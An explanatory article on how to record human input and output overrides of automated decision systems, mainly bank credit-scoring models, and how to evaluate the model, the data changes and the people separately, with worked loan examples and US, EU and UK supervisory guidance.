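# Tracking human overrides of model inputs and outputs when evaluating automated decision systems

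## What an override is and what a record of it must contain

An automated decision system runs data about a case through a model and returns a score, rating, forecast or recommendation. Banks use such systems to assess loan applicants, courts to assess defendants awaiting trial, child-welfare agencies to screen reports of neglect, retailers to order stock, and hospitals to warn doctors about risky prescriptions. In many of these settings, a person can override the model before a decision is made, either by changing the data it receives or by setting aside its output. The Open Risk Manual, an online reference work on risk management, describes overrides as a regular feature of credit rating and credit scoring.

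Overrides make an automated decision system harder to evaluate. Whether a set of loans turns out well, for example, depends on the model, the data and the people who changed the model's inputs or outputs. An evaluator who has only the final decisions and the outcomes cannot tell how much each contributed.

Bank supervisors have written detailed rules on overrides, partly because an override can change how much capital a bank must hold. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a bank with its supervisor's permission uses its own models to calculate the capital required against its loans. An officer who improves a borrower's rating may therefore also reduce the capital behind the loan.

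### One application, two points of intervention

In an invented example, a bakery applies to a bank for a loan. A clerk enters figures from the bakery's accounts, including a yearly profit of €20,000, and a loan officer grades the quality of its management in a field the model provides for this. The model returns a 6% probability of default, which is the chance that the bakery fails to meet its obligations within a year. The bank lends only when this probability is 5% or lower, so it would refuse the loan on this score.

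The loan officer knows that the bakery spent €30,000 on flood repairs last year and regards the cost as a one-off, so the officer replaces €20,000 with €50,000 and runs the model again. The result is now 4%, and the bakery qualifies. The file then goes to a credit manager, who has learned that the hotel that buys a third of the bakery's bread is about to close. The model has no field for that, so the manager replaces the 4% with 8% and refuses the loan.

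The officer made an *input override*, which is a deliberate change to the data a model receives in a particular case, before the model produces its output or produces it again. Leaving out a variable also counts, as it does in the Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, the chapter of the international banking standards that covers these models. The manager made an *output override*, replacing the model's decision, rating or forecast with a different one. The 6% is the original output, the 4% is the re-scored output, and the refusal is the final decision.

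If the bank had kept only the original output and the final decision, the file would show a score that pointed to refusal, followed by a refusal. Nobody reading it would suspect an override, although two people had each moved the case across the limit.

### What does not count as an input override

Had the clerk typed €2,000 instead of €20,000, putting the zero back would be an ordinary data correction. So would entering the new year's accounts when they arrive. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes much of the detailed rulebook for banks, treats such updates as routine. The EBA's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017) tell banks to update their systems and review the rating as soon as possible when new information on a relevant variable comes in. (PD is the probability of default; LGD, loss given default, is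 the share of a loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults.)

An override differs from a correction in that it depends on judgement. *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019), which the European Central Bank wrote for the banks it supervises, defines overrides as manual adjustments based on subjective criteria, and includes changes to a model's input. The bakery earned €20,000, while the €50,000 is the officer's opinion about what a normal year would look like. Another officer might have added back only half the repair bill. Because an officer can enter an opinion and label it a correction, it makes sense to store the old value in both cases and separate overrides from corrections afterwards.

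The officer's grade for management quality is also an opinion, but it isn't an override, because the model's developers included it as an input and decided how much weight it should carry. The EBA's guidelines list qualitative variables within the model, overrides of inputs and overrides of outputs as separate uses of human judgement. They also call for clear criteria, so that different officers fill in the same field in the same way. A colleague who later raised the grade from "fair" to "good" against those criteria would be overriding an input.

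An adjustment to a whole portfolio also differs in that it uses no knowledge about any single borrower. A bank might raise every bakery's default probability by a fifth because flour prices have doubled. The EBA describes one such adjustment for loans already in default. If the long-run average loss does not reflect current economic conditions, and nothing in the model captures them, the bank adjusts the average and documents the average and the adjustment separately. *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), calls model adjustments an important risk management tool. These adjustments need their own record, because an evaluator who mixed them with case-by-case overrides would count one committee decision as thousands of decisions by officers.

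The ECB also distinguishes overrides from rating transfers. If a guarantor's support is so strong that the borrower carries the same risk as the guarantor, the bank may transfer the guarantor's rating to the borrower, and this is not an override. Raising a subsidiary's rating by hand because its parent company looks strong is an override.

### The contents of the record

The record of each case needs ten items. The table gives the bakery's entry for each item and the question that nobody can answer if that item is missing.

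| Item | The bakery's entry | Unanswerable without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original input | Profit of €20,000 | Did the officer replace a wrong figure or a right one? |
| Altered input | Profit of €50,000 | How far did the officer move the figure, and did later accounts bear it out? |
| Original output | 6% | What would the bank have done if nobody had intervened? |
| Re-scored output | 4% | How much of the gap between the model's first answer and the final decision came from the changed data? |
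| Final decision | Refusal, at an assigned 8% | What did the bank actually do? |
| Who made and who approved each change | Loan officer and branch head; credit manager and credit director | Do some people's overrides turn out better than others', and did a second person check them? |
| Reason | Flood repairs; loss of a major customer | Did the person know something the model lacked, or simply disagree with it? |
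| Time | 3 March; 5 March | What could the person have known at that moment? |
| Model version | 3.2 | Which model does the evidence count for or against? |
| Later outcome | None, because the bank did not lend | Which of the figures came closest to what happened? |

Most of these items appear somewhere in the banking rules, though not in one list. The Basel Committee requires banks to keep rating histories with the dates, the method, the key data, the person or model responsible, and the timing and circumstances of any default. The EBA's guidelines require banks to record each override's scale, rationale and date, and the person who performed and approved it. In its current guide to internal models, ECB (2026), the European Central Bank expects a register of models that includes the main changes to each model and their versions. None of these passages lists the re-scored output among the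 items to store. A bank can rebuild that output only if it has kept the altered input and a working copy of the model version that produced the score.

The model version matters most when a bank replaces its model. In a published answer to a bank's question, the EBA explained how to treat old overrides when calibrating a new model. If an input was changed and the new model still uses it, as it might with profit, the bank should still apply the changed figure to that past case. For output overrides, the bank should rely on the grades it assigned at the time. If those are missing or no longer fit, for example because the new model has a different set of grades, the bank must treat the gap as a deficiency in its data, correct for it as far as possible and add a safety margin to its estimates. In the bakery's case, the bank can enter €50,000 into version 4, but the manager's 8% was a response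 to the 4% from version 3.2, and nobody knows how the manager would have responded to a different score.

Of everything in the record, the reasons for overrides help most in repairing a model. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Input and Output Overrides*, which applies to models of all types, requires development and validation teams to study these reasons and assess whether weaknesses in the model cause the overrides. If thirty officers in a year add back flood repairs, the model probably needs a field for exceptional costs. The EBA wants banks to offer a predefined list of justifications wherever they can, so that such cases can be counted. An officer in a hurry will pick the nearest entry, so it seems sensible to add a line of free text beside the list.

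Recording who made each override is useful for more than discipline. Article 172(3) of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, the provision behind the question that the EBA answered, requires banks to analyse how overridden cases performed, including the cases that a particular person overrode. One officer may be good at assessing bakeries while another is merely generous, and their overrides could look useless if the results were averaged together.

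The outcome is the hardest item to obtain. The bank refused the bakery a loan, so it will never learn whether the bakery would have repaid or whether the manager was right. A recorded outcome may also be someone's judgement. Banks sometimes classify a borrower as in default because an officer considers repayment unlikely, before any payment falls far behind. The ECB expects clear guidance for such outcomes and regular checks that different people do not label cases in systematically different ways. It would also be prudent to check that the person who overrode the score did not decide whether the loan was in default.

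The record must also include cases that nobody changed, because they are needed to calculate the override rate, the share of cases that people overrode. The ECB divides the number of customers with overrides by the number of customers in the validation sample, after excluding those with outdated ratings or accounts, transferred ratings or certain failures in the rating process. If 40 of 1,000 customers have overrides and 200 others are excluded, the rate is 5%, compared with 4% if all customers were counted. The ECB's figure also pools input and output overrides, so a 5% rate could come entirely from officers changing the accounts or entirely from managers changing the scores.

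### Three questions to keep apart

With a full record, an evaluator can separately assess the quality of the model, the data, and the changes that people made.

A fair test of the model uses data that somebody has checked. If the clerk had misread the bakery's accounts, the 6% would be weak evidence about the model. The evaluator checks data quality by comparing the recorded inputs with the source documents, and the Basel Committee requires banks to vet model inputs for accuracy, completeness and appropriateness. The record of overrides shows only the figures that someone thought to change, so the evaluator also has to check a sample of untouched cases for errors that nobody noticed. To judge people's changes, the evaluator compares the outcomes with the scores before and after each change, and keeps the officer's changes separate from the manager's. Scoring the same portfolio on the original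 data, on the altered data and again after the output overrides measures the effect of each step.

These comparisons need a definition of "good", and there are two for a model that predicts probabilities. *Calibration* is agreement between the predicted probabilities and the frequencies that later occur. Suppose a model gives each of 100 borrowers a 5% probability of default. If five default, the model is well calibrated for this group. If twelve default, its predictions were too low, unless the extra defaults were bad luck. The ECB has banks check this with the Jeffreys test, which uses the observed defaults to calculate the probability that the true default rate is below the predicted one. With five defaults, that probability is close to one half. With twelve, it is less than half of one percent, so bad luck is not a convincing explanation.

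*Discriminatory power* is the ability to rank risky cases above safe ones. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen bad case as riskier than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. For example, a model might give default probabilities of 20% and 8% to two borrowers who later default, and 10%, 5% and 2% to three who repay. There are six pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, and the model ranks five of them correctly. Its one error is to rank the 10% repayer as riskier than the 8% defaulter, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

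A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Halving all five probabilities would leave the AUC at 0.83, because the order would not change, but would also halve the expected number of defaults. A portfolio-wide adjustment that keeps the order therefore affects only calibration. Overriding a single case can also change the ranking. If an officer had raised the second defaulter's probability from 8% to 12%, all six pairs would be in the right order and the AUC would be 1. If the officer had instead cut the first defaulter's probability from 20% to 4%, only three pairs would be in the right order and the AUC would drop to 0.5.

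An evaluator therefore has to know which probabilities went into the calculation. The ECB's instructions apply the test to the final probability, including any override, and keep customers with overrides in the sample. Under these instructions, an AUC of 1 in the example would measure the model and the officer together. The consultation draft of the EBA's *supervisory handbook on the validation of IRB rating systems* (2022) expects a bank's validators to measure performance both before and after overrides, which they can do only if the bank has kept both sets of figures.

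## A worked example: one loan portfolio scored three ways

An invented bank receives 1,000 loan applications in a year. Its model scores each applicant, and a higher score means a safer applicant. For simplicity, the model predicts a 2% default rate for every applicant above the cutoff and 20% for every applicant below it. Using the data as first recorded, the model scores 700 applicants above the cutoff and 300 below.

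If the officers followed the model, they would lend to all 700 and refuse the other 300. Instead they refuse 50 of the 700 (called a *high-side override* in credit scoring) and accept 50 of the 300 despite their scores (a *low-side override*). They bring another 50 of the 300 over the cutoff by raising the income on the application and rerunning the model.

| Applicants | Score on original data | What the officers did | Defaults | Default rate |
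|---|---|---|---|---|
| 650 | Above cutoff | Accepted | 13 | 2% |
| 50 | Above cutoff | Refused by output override | Unknown | Unknown |
| 50 | Below cutoff | Accepted by output override | 10 | 20% |
| 50 | Below cutoff | Raised the income, then accepted | 10 | 20% |
| 200 | Below cutoff | Refused | Unknown | Unknown |

The bank therefore makes 750 loans, of which 33 default. Whether those defaults count against the model depends on which overrides the bank has recorded.

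| Overrides on file | Loans counted as above the cutoff (2% predicted) | Loans counted as below it (20% predicted) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 defaults in 750 (4.4%) | No loans |
| Output overrides only | 23 defaults in 700 (3.3%) | 10 defaults in 50 (20%) |
| Output and input overrides | 13 defaults in 650 (2%) | 20 defaults in 100 (20%) |

Without override records, a validator assumes that every approved applicant scored above the cutoff. The validator then finds more than twice as many defaults as the model predicted, which makes the model look badly wrong.

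Flagging the output overrides removes only part of the excess. The 50 applicants with raised incomes still appear as ordinary high scorers, because the bank kept only the score the model gave after the change. The remaining excess is unlikely to be due to luck. With 23 defaults in 700 loans, the Jeffreys test gives a probability of only about 1% that the true default rate is 2% or lower. A careful validator would probably recommend raising the predicted default rate for high scorers to 3.3%, and the bank would then overstate the risk of the other 650 borrowers, whom the model had assessed correctly.

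Once the bank also has the input overrides on file, the 50 applicants go back below the cutoff. The observed default rates now match the predictions in both bands. The extra defaults came from risky applicants whom officers had moved above the cutoff.

### If the new incomes were right

Now suppose that the 50 applicants did earn more than their applications showed. The bank's data feed had left out income from second jobs, and the officers entered the full amount from payslips. These changes would be corrections, not overrides. Suppose also that only 1 of the 50 defaults, instead of 10.

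On the corrected data, 14 of 700 high scorers default (2%) and 10 of 50 low scorers do (20%), so the model's predictions are again correct. On the original data, only 11 of 100 low scorers default, against a prediction of 20%, because the feed loses income data. A validator who had only the original data might conclude that the model overestimated the risk of low scorers and reduce its predictions for them, leaving the feed unfixed.

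In both versions of the story, the file shows that someone raised an income, the score rose and the bank made a loan. The outcomes help to tell the two versions apart, since 10 defaults in 50 fit the original score and 1 in 50 fits the new one. They aren't conclusive, because people with accurately stated incomes can default for reasons the model doesn't include, so the validator should also compare a sample of the changed incomes with the payslips.

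### Dividing the change in error between inputs and outputs

The same reasoning works for any measure of error, which can be written as L. If an evaluator calculates L on the same cases for the original output, the re-scored output and the final output, then:

**L(final) − L(original) = [L(re-scored) − L(original)] + [L(final) − L(re-scored)]**

The first bracket is the *input effect*, the change in error that came with altering the data. The second is the *output effect*, the change in error that came with replacing the model's output on the altered data. The equation always holds because the two L(re-scored) terms cancel.

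For the bank, the score is the sum, over all 750 loans, of the squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for a default, 0 for repayment). Dividing the sum by the number of loans would give the Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error. A defaulter whom the model rated at 2% adds 0.98², or about 0.96, while one rated at 20% adds 0.64. The final output has to be a probability too, so this example assumes that the bank records a 2% chance of default for every loan it approves. For cases that nobody changed, the re-scored output is the original one.

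| | Original | Re-scored | Final | Input effect | Output effect | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers raised incomes wrongly (10 of 50 default) | 28.74 | 30.36 | 31.98 | +1.62 | +1.62 | +3.24 |
| Officers raised incomes correctly (1 of 50 defaults) | 23.34 | 21.72 | 23.34 | −1.62 | +1.62 | 0 |

In the second row, the total change is zero because the officers' corrections removed as much error as their output overrides added. An evaluator who compared only the original and final outputs would wrongly conclude that the officers had made no difference.

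Business forecasters already use a similar calculation, called forecast value added. *Forecasting (2020)*, a review of forecasting methods, gives the example of a company whose simplest forecast is 60% accurate. Its statistical model is 65% accurate, but accuracy drops to 62% after managers adjust the model's forecasts. The model therefore raised accuracy by five percentage points, and their adjustments lowered it by three. The identity applies the same step-by-step comparison to changes in the data.

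The calculation requires known outcomes, so it covers the 750 loans and leaves out the 50 applicants with good scores whom the officers refused. It also requires all three outputs to be on one scale. If the bank stores the final output only as "accept" or "refuse", the evaluator has to convert the two model outputs into decisions, and the choice of L can then reverse the conclusion.

In the version where the officers raised incomes wrongly, each wrong decision can be counted as one error. Following the original scores, the bank would have made 93 errors, accepting 13 borrowers who defaulted and refusing 80 who repaid. The officers' decisions produced only 33 errors, all of them loans that defaulted. The overrides were a great success by this count, but it treats all errors as equal, and a default usually costs a lender more than a missed customer does, as Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues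 (2024) point out in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, their work on testing credit models. The overrides added 80 good loans and 20 defaults, so they paid off only if a default costs less than four times what a good loan earns.

The identity is also only arithmetic, so it does not predict what would happen if the bank changed its rules. If the bank stopped officers from editing incomes, they might accept the same 50 applicants by output override. The input effect would then disappear, the output effect would double, and the bank would make the same loans.

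### Why deleting the overridden cases biases the test

A validator who distrusts the overridden cases might drop them all and test the model on the rest. This leaves 650 loans, with a default rate of 2%. None of them went to low scorers, so the validator can't test the 20% prediction.

Even the 2% is reliable only if the 50 applicants whom the officers refused were no riskier than the other 650. Suppose the officers judged well and 15 of those 50 would have defaulted. The true default rate among the 700 high scorers would then be 28 in 700, or 4%, but a test on the remaining loans would still give 2%. Officers override the model when they think it is wrong, so the better their judgement, the more of its mistakes a validator discards by deleting the overridden cases.

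Keeping the cases can cause a different bias. An officer who accepts a weak applicant may also ask for a guarantor or offer a smaller loan. If the borrower then repays, the original score may still have been accurate, because the officer changed the risk as well as the decision. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) describes the same dilemma in hospitals that predict which patients will be readmitted and phone some of them to prevent it. Including the patients who got a call biases the outcomes, but excluding them leaves an unrepresentative group because hospitals choose whom to call.

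Chen and colleagues start by assigning the intervention at random, so that the people who do not receive it are representative. Testing a model only on those people leaves a smaller sample, which makes the estimate less precise and may leave the result inconclusive. Chen and colleagues therefore bring the treated group back in. They estimate how likely each person was to have the outcome without the intervention, and reweight the treated cases accordingly. Simply averaging the two groups' results can lead an evaluator to choose the worse of two models if the worse model's predictions follow the effect of the intervention more closely.

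A lender can run a similar test by approving some applications at random. Kozodoi and colleagues had data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applications this way. Borrowers fell at least three months behind on 66% of these loans, compared with 39% of the loans that Monedo had approved in the normal way. Estimates of the model's AUC that used only normally approved loans were off by about 0.12 on average.

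Kozodoi and colleagues reduced that error to about 0.01 by including the rejected applicants. Their method uses an earlier score as each rejected applicant's probability of default, simulates an outcome from that probability, and calculates the AUC for accepted and rejected applicants together. It repeats the simulation many times and averages the results.

Overrides make this kind of repair harder. The recorded data show why each outcome is missing if the lender always follows the score, but not if an officer refuses someone because of a court judgment that the model never receives. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated this by reversing a growing share of the model's acceptances based on a characteristic hidden from it. Their estimates became less accurate as the share grew, but stayed more accurate than a test on accepted loans alone.

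The same problem limits what the invented bank can conclude about its low scorers. The 20% default rate comes from 100 applicants the officers picked. If the officers picked well, the other 200 might be much riskier, and the model's 20% would be too low for the band as a whole. Accepting a few low scorers at random would show whether this is true.

Override groups are often small, so their default rates need confidence intervals. With 10 defaults in 50 loans, the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 34%. The 1 default in 50 among the corrected incomes is enough to rule out a true rate of 20%, but not one of 8%. An officer with one default in five overrides also has a 20% default rate, but the interval runs from under 1% to about 72%. Ranking officers on such figures would mostly reflect luck. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many cases, so the bank may have to combine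 several years of overrides before it can judge individual officers.

### Whether only the joint result matters

All of this assumes that the model's own performance is worth knowing. One could object that an evaluator should measure only the joint result of the person and the model, since the bank earns or loses money on the loans it actually makes, not on a set of decisions that nobody carried out.

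The objection has good experimental support. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) had 1,083 people decide whether to hire each of 25 fictional applicants. An applicant's quality depended on the job, which only the participants could see, and on a personality type, which only the algorithm could see. Every applicant for an engineering job was good, and the participants had the information to work this out.

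Without advice, participants made the right decision 69.5% of the time. The algorithm that was most accurate on its own would have been right about 76% of the time, and people who received its advice were right 76.2% of the time. A second algorithm disregarded the engineers and gave the best advice it could about everyone else. On its own, it could not have been more accurate than the first, yet the people it advised were right 81.6% of the time. They also overrode its advice more often, in 25.6% of decisions compared with 19.7% for the first algorithm. Choosing between the two by their own accuracy, or by how rarely people overrode them, would have meant picking the one that led to less accurate decisions.

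Advice that people follow only sometimes can also do harm. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model a person who follows the algorithm with probability θ and otherwise follows old practice. In one of their examples, old practice earns 0.50 and the algorithm earns 0.55 if always followed. Their formula gives 0.455 when the person follows the algorithm 90% of the time and 0.275 when they follow it half the time, both below old practice.

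The loss arises because the decisions come in sequence. A doctor might accept the algorithm's suggestion of an unfamiliar treatment and then manage the next stage out of habit, in a way that doesn't suit that treatment. When Grand-Clément and Pauphilet change the example so that the doctor's habit suits the new treatment better than the algorithm's next step does, following the advice half the time yields 0.775, more than either policy yields alone.

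So a model's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well people will do with it, but it is also hard to tell from the joint result what needs fixing. McLaughlin and Spiess divide the joint result into two parts. The first is the result if everyone followed the recommendations and decided unaided wherever the algorithm gave none. The second is the gain or loss from people doing something else, which corresponds to the output effect in the loan example. In their experiment, departures from the advice made no overall difference with the most accurate algorithm and improved the results with the other three. They could calculate this only because they knew what each algorithm had recommended.

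A joint result can also look good when the model would have done better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. In one task, spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with AI, but the AI alone scored 73%. In another, classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73% alone, and together they scored 90%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls the bird pattern complementarity, and uses the term automation for situations where the AI should replace the person. An evaluator who has only the joint score cannot tell which situation applies.

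When people are there to catch a model's mistakes, the joint score can hide the failure that matters most, which is missing those mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) asked 416 people to judge material such as factual answers and the plans of AI agents. One form of help used Google's Gemini model to break a question into parts and suggest answers to most of them. With this help, people's overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. But their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions that Gemini got wrong when it worked alone, and rose on the questions it got right. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not prove that the help caused the change.

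They therefore count how often the person is right and the model wrong separately from how often the reverse is true. Among the invented bank's 750 loans, the officers approved 80 good borrowers and 20 defaulters whom the model had rejected. A single net figure would hide both numbers.

Joint results also go out of date. McLaughlin and Spiess note that people's response to a recommendation depends on the whole pattern of advice they receive, so officers who improve on one model may not improve on its replacement. People may also learn which advice to trust. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected, and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included experiments in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Joint results tended to be better in those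 experiments, but the evidence is tentative because no study varied the feedback at random. A bank that shows officers how their past overrides turned out may therefore get a different joint result from one that doesn't.

Each measure informs a different decision. Developers need the model's error on checked data to decide whether to recalibrate or replace the model. The input effect helps a bank decide whether to repair a data feed or restrict who may edit income figures, and the output effect helps it decide how much discretion officers should have. The joint result is the right measure for deciding whether to use the whole arrangement, if there is something to compare it with.

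The most useful comparison is with the same people working without the model. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, make this comparison possible by randomly choosing which cases come with a recommendation. Analysts can then estimate how much the recommendations change the rate of wrong decisions, even when some outcomes are missing. When they compare the model alone with people, missing outcomes generally let them estimate only a range for the difference.

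## United States bank guidance on overrides, 1997 to 2026

For almost three decades, US bank supervisors told lenders to record overrides and track their outcomes. At first, the supervisors worried mainly about loan officers who ignored good models. Later, they also treated overrides as evidence that a model might be bad. In April 2026, they withdrew the main documents on the subject.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the bulletin *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), with a detailed appendix, after its examiners found banks misusing scoring models. Some banks lacked the trained staff or the records to monitor a model, and some overrode it excessively.

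### Policy, information and intuition

The OCC sorted overrides into three kinds by reason. A *policy override* follows a rule that management has set for certain applications, such as refusing anyone with a recent bankruptcy, whatever the score. An *informational override* relies on something the model doesn't take into account, such as large deposits at the bank or good collateral. An *intuitive override* is based on what the OCC called "gut feeling".

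If policy overrides turn out badly, management should change the rule behind them, since retraining the officers who followed it would not help. Informational overrides that turn out well may point to a variable that the model's developers could add. A validator can check intuitive overrides only by their outcomes.

The OCC therefore wanted banks to produce a special report on all overrides, grouped by reason, to show whether the overrides complied with policy and how the loans performed. It also recommended a chronology log, a record of events that affect lending, such as a change in strategy. Without one, a bank may struggle to tell whether its results changed because the model got worse or because the bank began lending to different people.

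A bank can count this month's overrides straight away, but measuring their performance takes much longer. The OCC noted that a borrower's creditworthiness may not become apparent until 18 to 24 months after the loan.

### The two override rates

Vendors of scoring models calculated override rates in different ways, so the OCC recommended one formula for each direction:

**High-side override rate = refusals above the cutoff ÷ all applicants above the cutoff**

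**Low-side override rate = approvals below the cutoff ÷ all applicants below the cutoff**

The separate denominators keep a large group of high scorers from hiding the override rate among a small group of low scorers. In the earlier example of 1,000 applications, officers overrode the model in 150 cases, or 15% of the total. The OCC's formulas, applied to the original scores, show that officers refused 50 of 700 high scorers (7.1%) and approved 100 of 300 low scorers (33.3%), so they overrode the model's refusals at a much higher rate than its approvals.

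The formulas don't specify which score to use when someone has changed the data. Fifty of those 100 low scorers got their loans because officers raised the income on the application and ran the model again. If the bank uses the new scores, it has 750 applicants above the cutoff and 250 below, and the rates change.

| Score used | High-side rate | Low-side rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 of 700 (7.1%) | 100 of 300 (33.3%) |
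| Re-scored | 50 of 750 (6.7%) | 50 of 250 (20%) |

An officer under pressure to reduce overrides could therefore change the applicant's recorded income instead of overriding the decision. The low-side override rate would fall even though the bank made the same loans. Calculating both rates from the original scores prevents this.

The OCC wanted each bank to adopt its own maximum override rates. It set no universal limit and accepted that a reasonable level depends on the product and on whether the model makes the decision or merely informs it. Overrides might also rise when a bank moves from human judgement to an automated system, until staff gain confidence in the scores. Banks were to phase out overrides they could not show to be effective.

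### The gray area around the cutoff

Some banks used a band of scores instead of a single cutoff. In the OCC's example, an analyst reviews every application that scores between 190 and 210. These banks counted only refusals above the band and approvals below it as overrides, and left out decisions in the "gray area" within it. The OCC considered this inappropriate and recommended using the upper score, 210 in the example, as the cutoff for override analysis.

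The choice can make a large difference. Suppose 600 of 1,000 applicants score above 210, 250 fall in the band from 190 to 210, and 150 score below 190. The bank refuses 30 applicants in the top group and approves 150 in the band and 6 in the bottom group.

| Method | High-side rate | Low-side rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the band | 30 of 600 (5%) | 6 of 150 (4%) |
| Use 210 as the cutoff | 30 of 600 (5%) | 156 of 400 (39%) |

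Leaving out the band removes almost all the decisions in which people used their discretion. It also lets a bank lower its low-side rate by widening the band, without changing its lending.

The OCC argued that the gray area provides evidence of how well the scorecard assesses marginal applicants. If the model predicts a 10% default rate in the gray area and 15 of the 150 approved applicants default, the analysts' picks have done no better than the model predicted for the whole group. If only 5 default, the analysts may be noticing something that the model does not capture.

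Arguably, the model makes no decision within the band, so an analyst who approves an application there has not overridden it. The 39% treats every referral as a refusal and partly reflects the width of the band, which management chose. But that is no reason to ignore the outcomes. A bank could report the band on a separate line, showing the 150 approvals and their results separately from the 6 at the bottom.

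Lenders can also avoid the problem by having the system make a recommendation in every case. The OCC's *Retail Lending* (2021), a handbook for its examiners, describes automated systems with four results: approve, decline, recommended approve and recommended decline. Applications with a recommendation generally go to staff. The lender can then count an approval after a "recommended decline" as an output override without having to settle where the cutoff lies.

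### Overrides and fair lending

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, religion, sex and marital status. One form of discrimination is disparate treatment, or treating similar applicants differently on one of these grounds. The OCC reasoned that if a bank decides by score alone, applicants with different scores are not similar in creditworthiness, so different decisions about them are not disparate treatment. Once staff can override the score, the score alone no longer determines who gets a loan.

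OCC examiners therefore paid particular attention to overrides. They could start with comparison-group applicants whom the bank had approved by override, find protected-group applicants whom it had refused at about the same score, and ask whether the refused applicants were as well qualified. They could also start with protected-group applicants whom the bank had refused by override and compare them with approved applicants from the comparison group.

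Suppose a bank approves 12 of 100 white applicants who score just below the cutoff, but only 3 of 100 Black applicants with the same scores. The gap justifies opening the files and checking the recorded reason for each override first. It doesn't prove discrimination, because the 12 white applicants may have had larger deposits or better collateral. But if the bank approved white applicants because of their deposits and refused Black applicants with similar deposits, then deposits don't explain the gap.

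Unequal treatment can also happen before the model produces a score. The OCC warned about staff who characterise credit information subjectively when they enter it, or who help one applicant improve an application but not another.

For example, two applicants each left a second job off the form, and both would score 195 against a cutoff of 210. A loan officer asks the first applicant about other income and adds it, which raises the score to 215, but nobody asks the second. The bank approves the first application and refuses the second, in line with their final scores. An examiner who looked only for output overrides would find none, and one who matched applicants by final score would never compare these two.

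Comparing original scores would match them, since both were 195. The added income was real, so the officer's change was a data correction, not an override, and a bank that stored old values only for overrides would lose this evidence. Even a full log would have no earlier score if the officer asked about other income before running the model. The bank would then need to keep the application as the customer first submitted it, or require staff to ask every customer the same questions.

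As a remedy, the OCC told banks to set clear guidelines for giving all applicants similar help, to specify who may override a score and under what circumstances, and to train and supervise the staff involved.

### Overrides as evidence against the model

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC jointly issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which covered quantitative models throughout banking, from loan approval to the valuation of securities. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve reference number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, adopted the guidance in 2017.

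The text, which the OCC (2011) also published, describes overrides as users ignoring, altering or reversing a model's output based on their expert judgement. The agencies expected overrides with virtually any model. They took them as a sign that the model had limitations or was not performing as intended in some respect, and they told banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how well the overrides performed. The agencies concluded that a model often needs revision or redevelopment if people override it frequently or if their overrides consistently improve the results.

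This definition covers only changes to outputs. The OCC's *Model Risk Management*, a booklet for examiners, added that banks sometimes override a model by adjusting its inputs or assumptions. It called for model results with and without adjustments. That comparison shows the total change but does not separate the effects of input and output adjustments.

The agencies also warned that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. A loan officer who earns a bonus for each new loan, for instance, has more reason to dispute a refusal than an approval. If a bank's records contain many low-side overrides and few high-side ones, its officers may have had no incentive to question the model's approvals, so the lack of objections is weak evidence that those approvals were sound.

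### Telling a weak model from weak discipline

In 1997, the main concern was that overrides would undermine a good model. The OCC wrote that excessive overrides negate the use of scoring. Ten years later, *Scoring and Modeling*, a chapter of the FDIC's manual for examining credit card lenders, similarly compared a high volume of overrides to having no cutoff at all. The 2011 guidance raises the opposite possibility, that staff override the model because it is wrong.

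The difference is one of emphasis, since the OCC had already told banks in 1997 to watch override levels for signs that a model was missing important factors. But the two explanations for a high override rate call for opposite remedies. A bank should restrict overrides if its officers are undisciplined and learn from them if its model is deficient, and only the outcomes can show which is the case.

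Three hypothetical banks each have 300 applicants below the cutoff and a model that predicts 20% of them will default. Officers at each bank approve 60 of the 300, so all three banks have a low-side override rate of 20%.

| Bank | Defaults among the 60 | Default rate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5% | Officers know something that the model lacks |
| B | 12 | 20% | Officers choose no better than the model's average |
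| C | 21 | 35% | Officers choose unusually risky applicants |

If the 60 borrowers at Bank A had a 20% risk of default, the chance of three or fewer defaults would be only about one in a thousand. Bank A should find out what its officers noticed and consider adding it to the model. Under the 2011 guidance, it would then test the old and new versions against actual outcomes, and keep revising the model if the new version did no better. Bank B's exceptions have shown little benefit, and Bank C should stop making exceptions until it understands what went wrong.

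These interpretations assume that the model's predicted default rate of 20% is right for all 300 low scorers. If their true default rate were 35%, Bank B's officers would have chosen well and the model would need recalibrating. As in the earlier loan example, Bank B would have to approve a few low scorers at random to measure the true rate.

High-side overrides are even harder to judge because the bank has no outcomes for the applicants it refused. It might learn something from how those applicants fared with other lenders.

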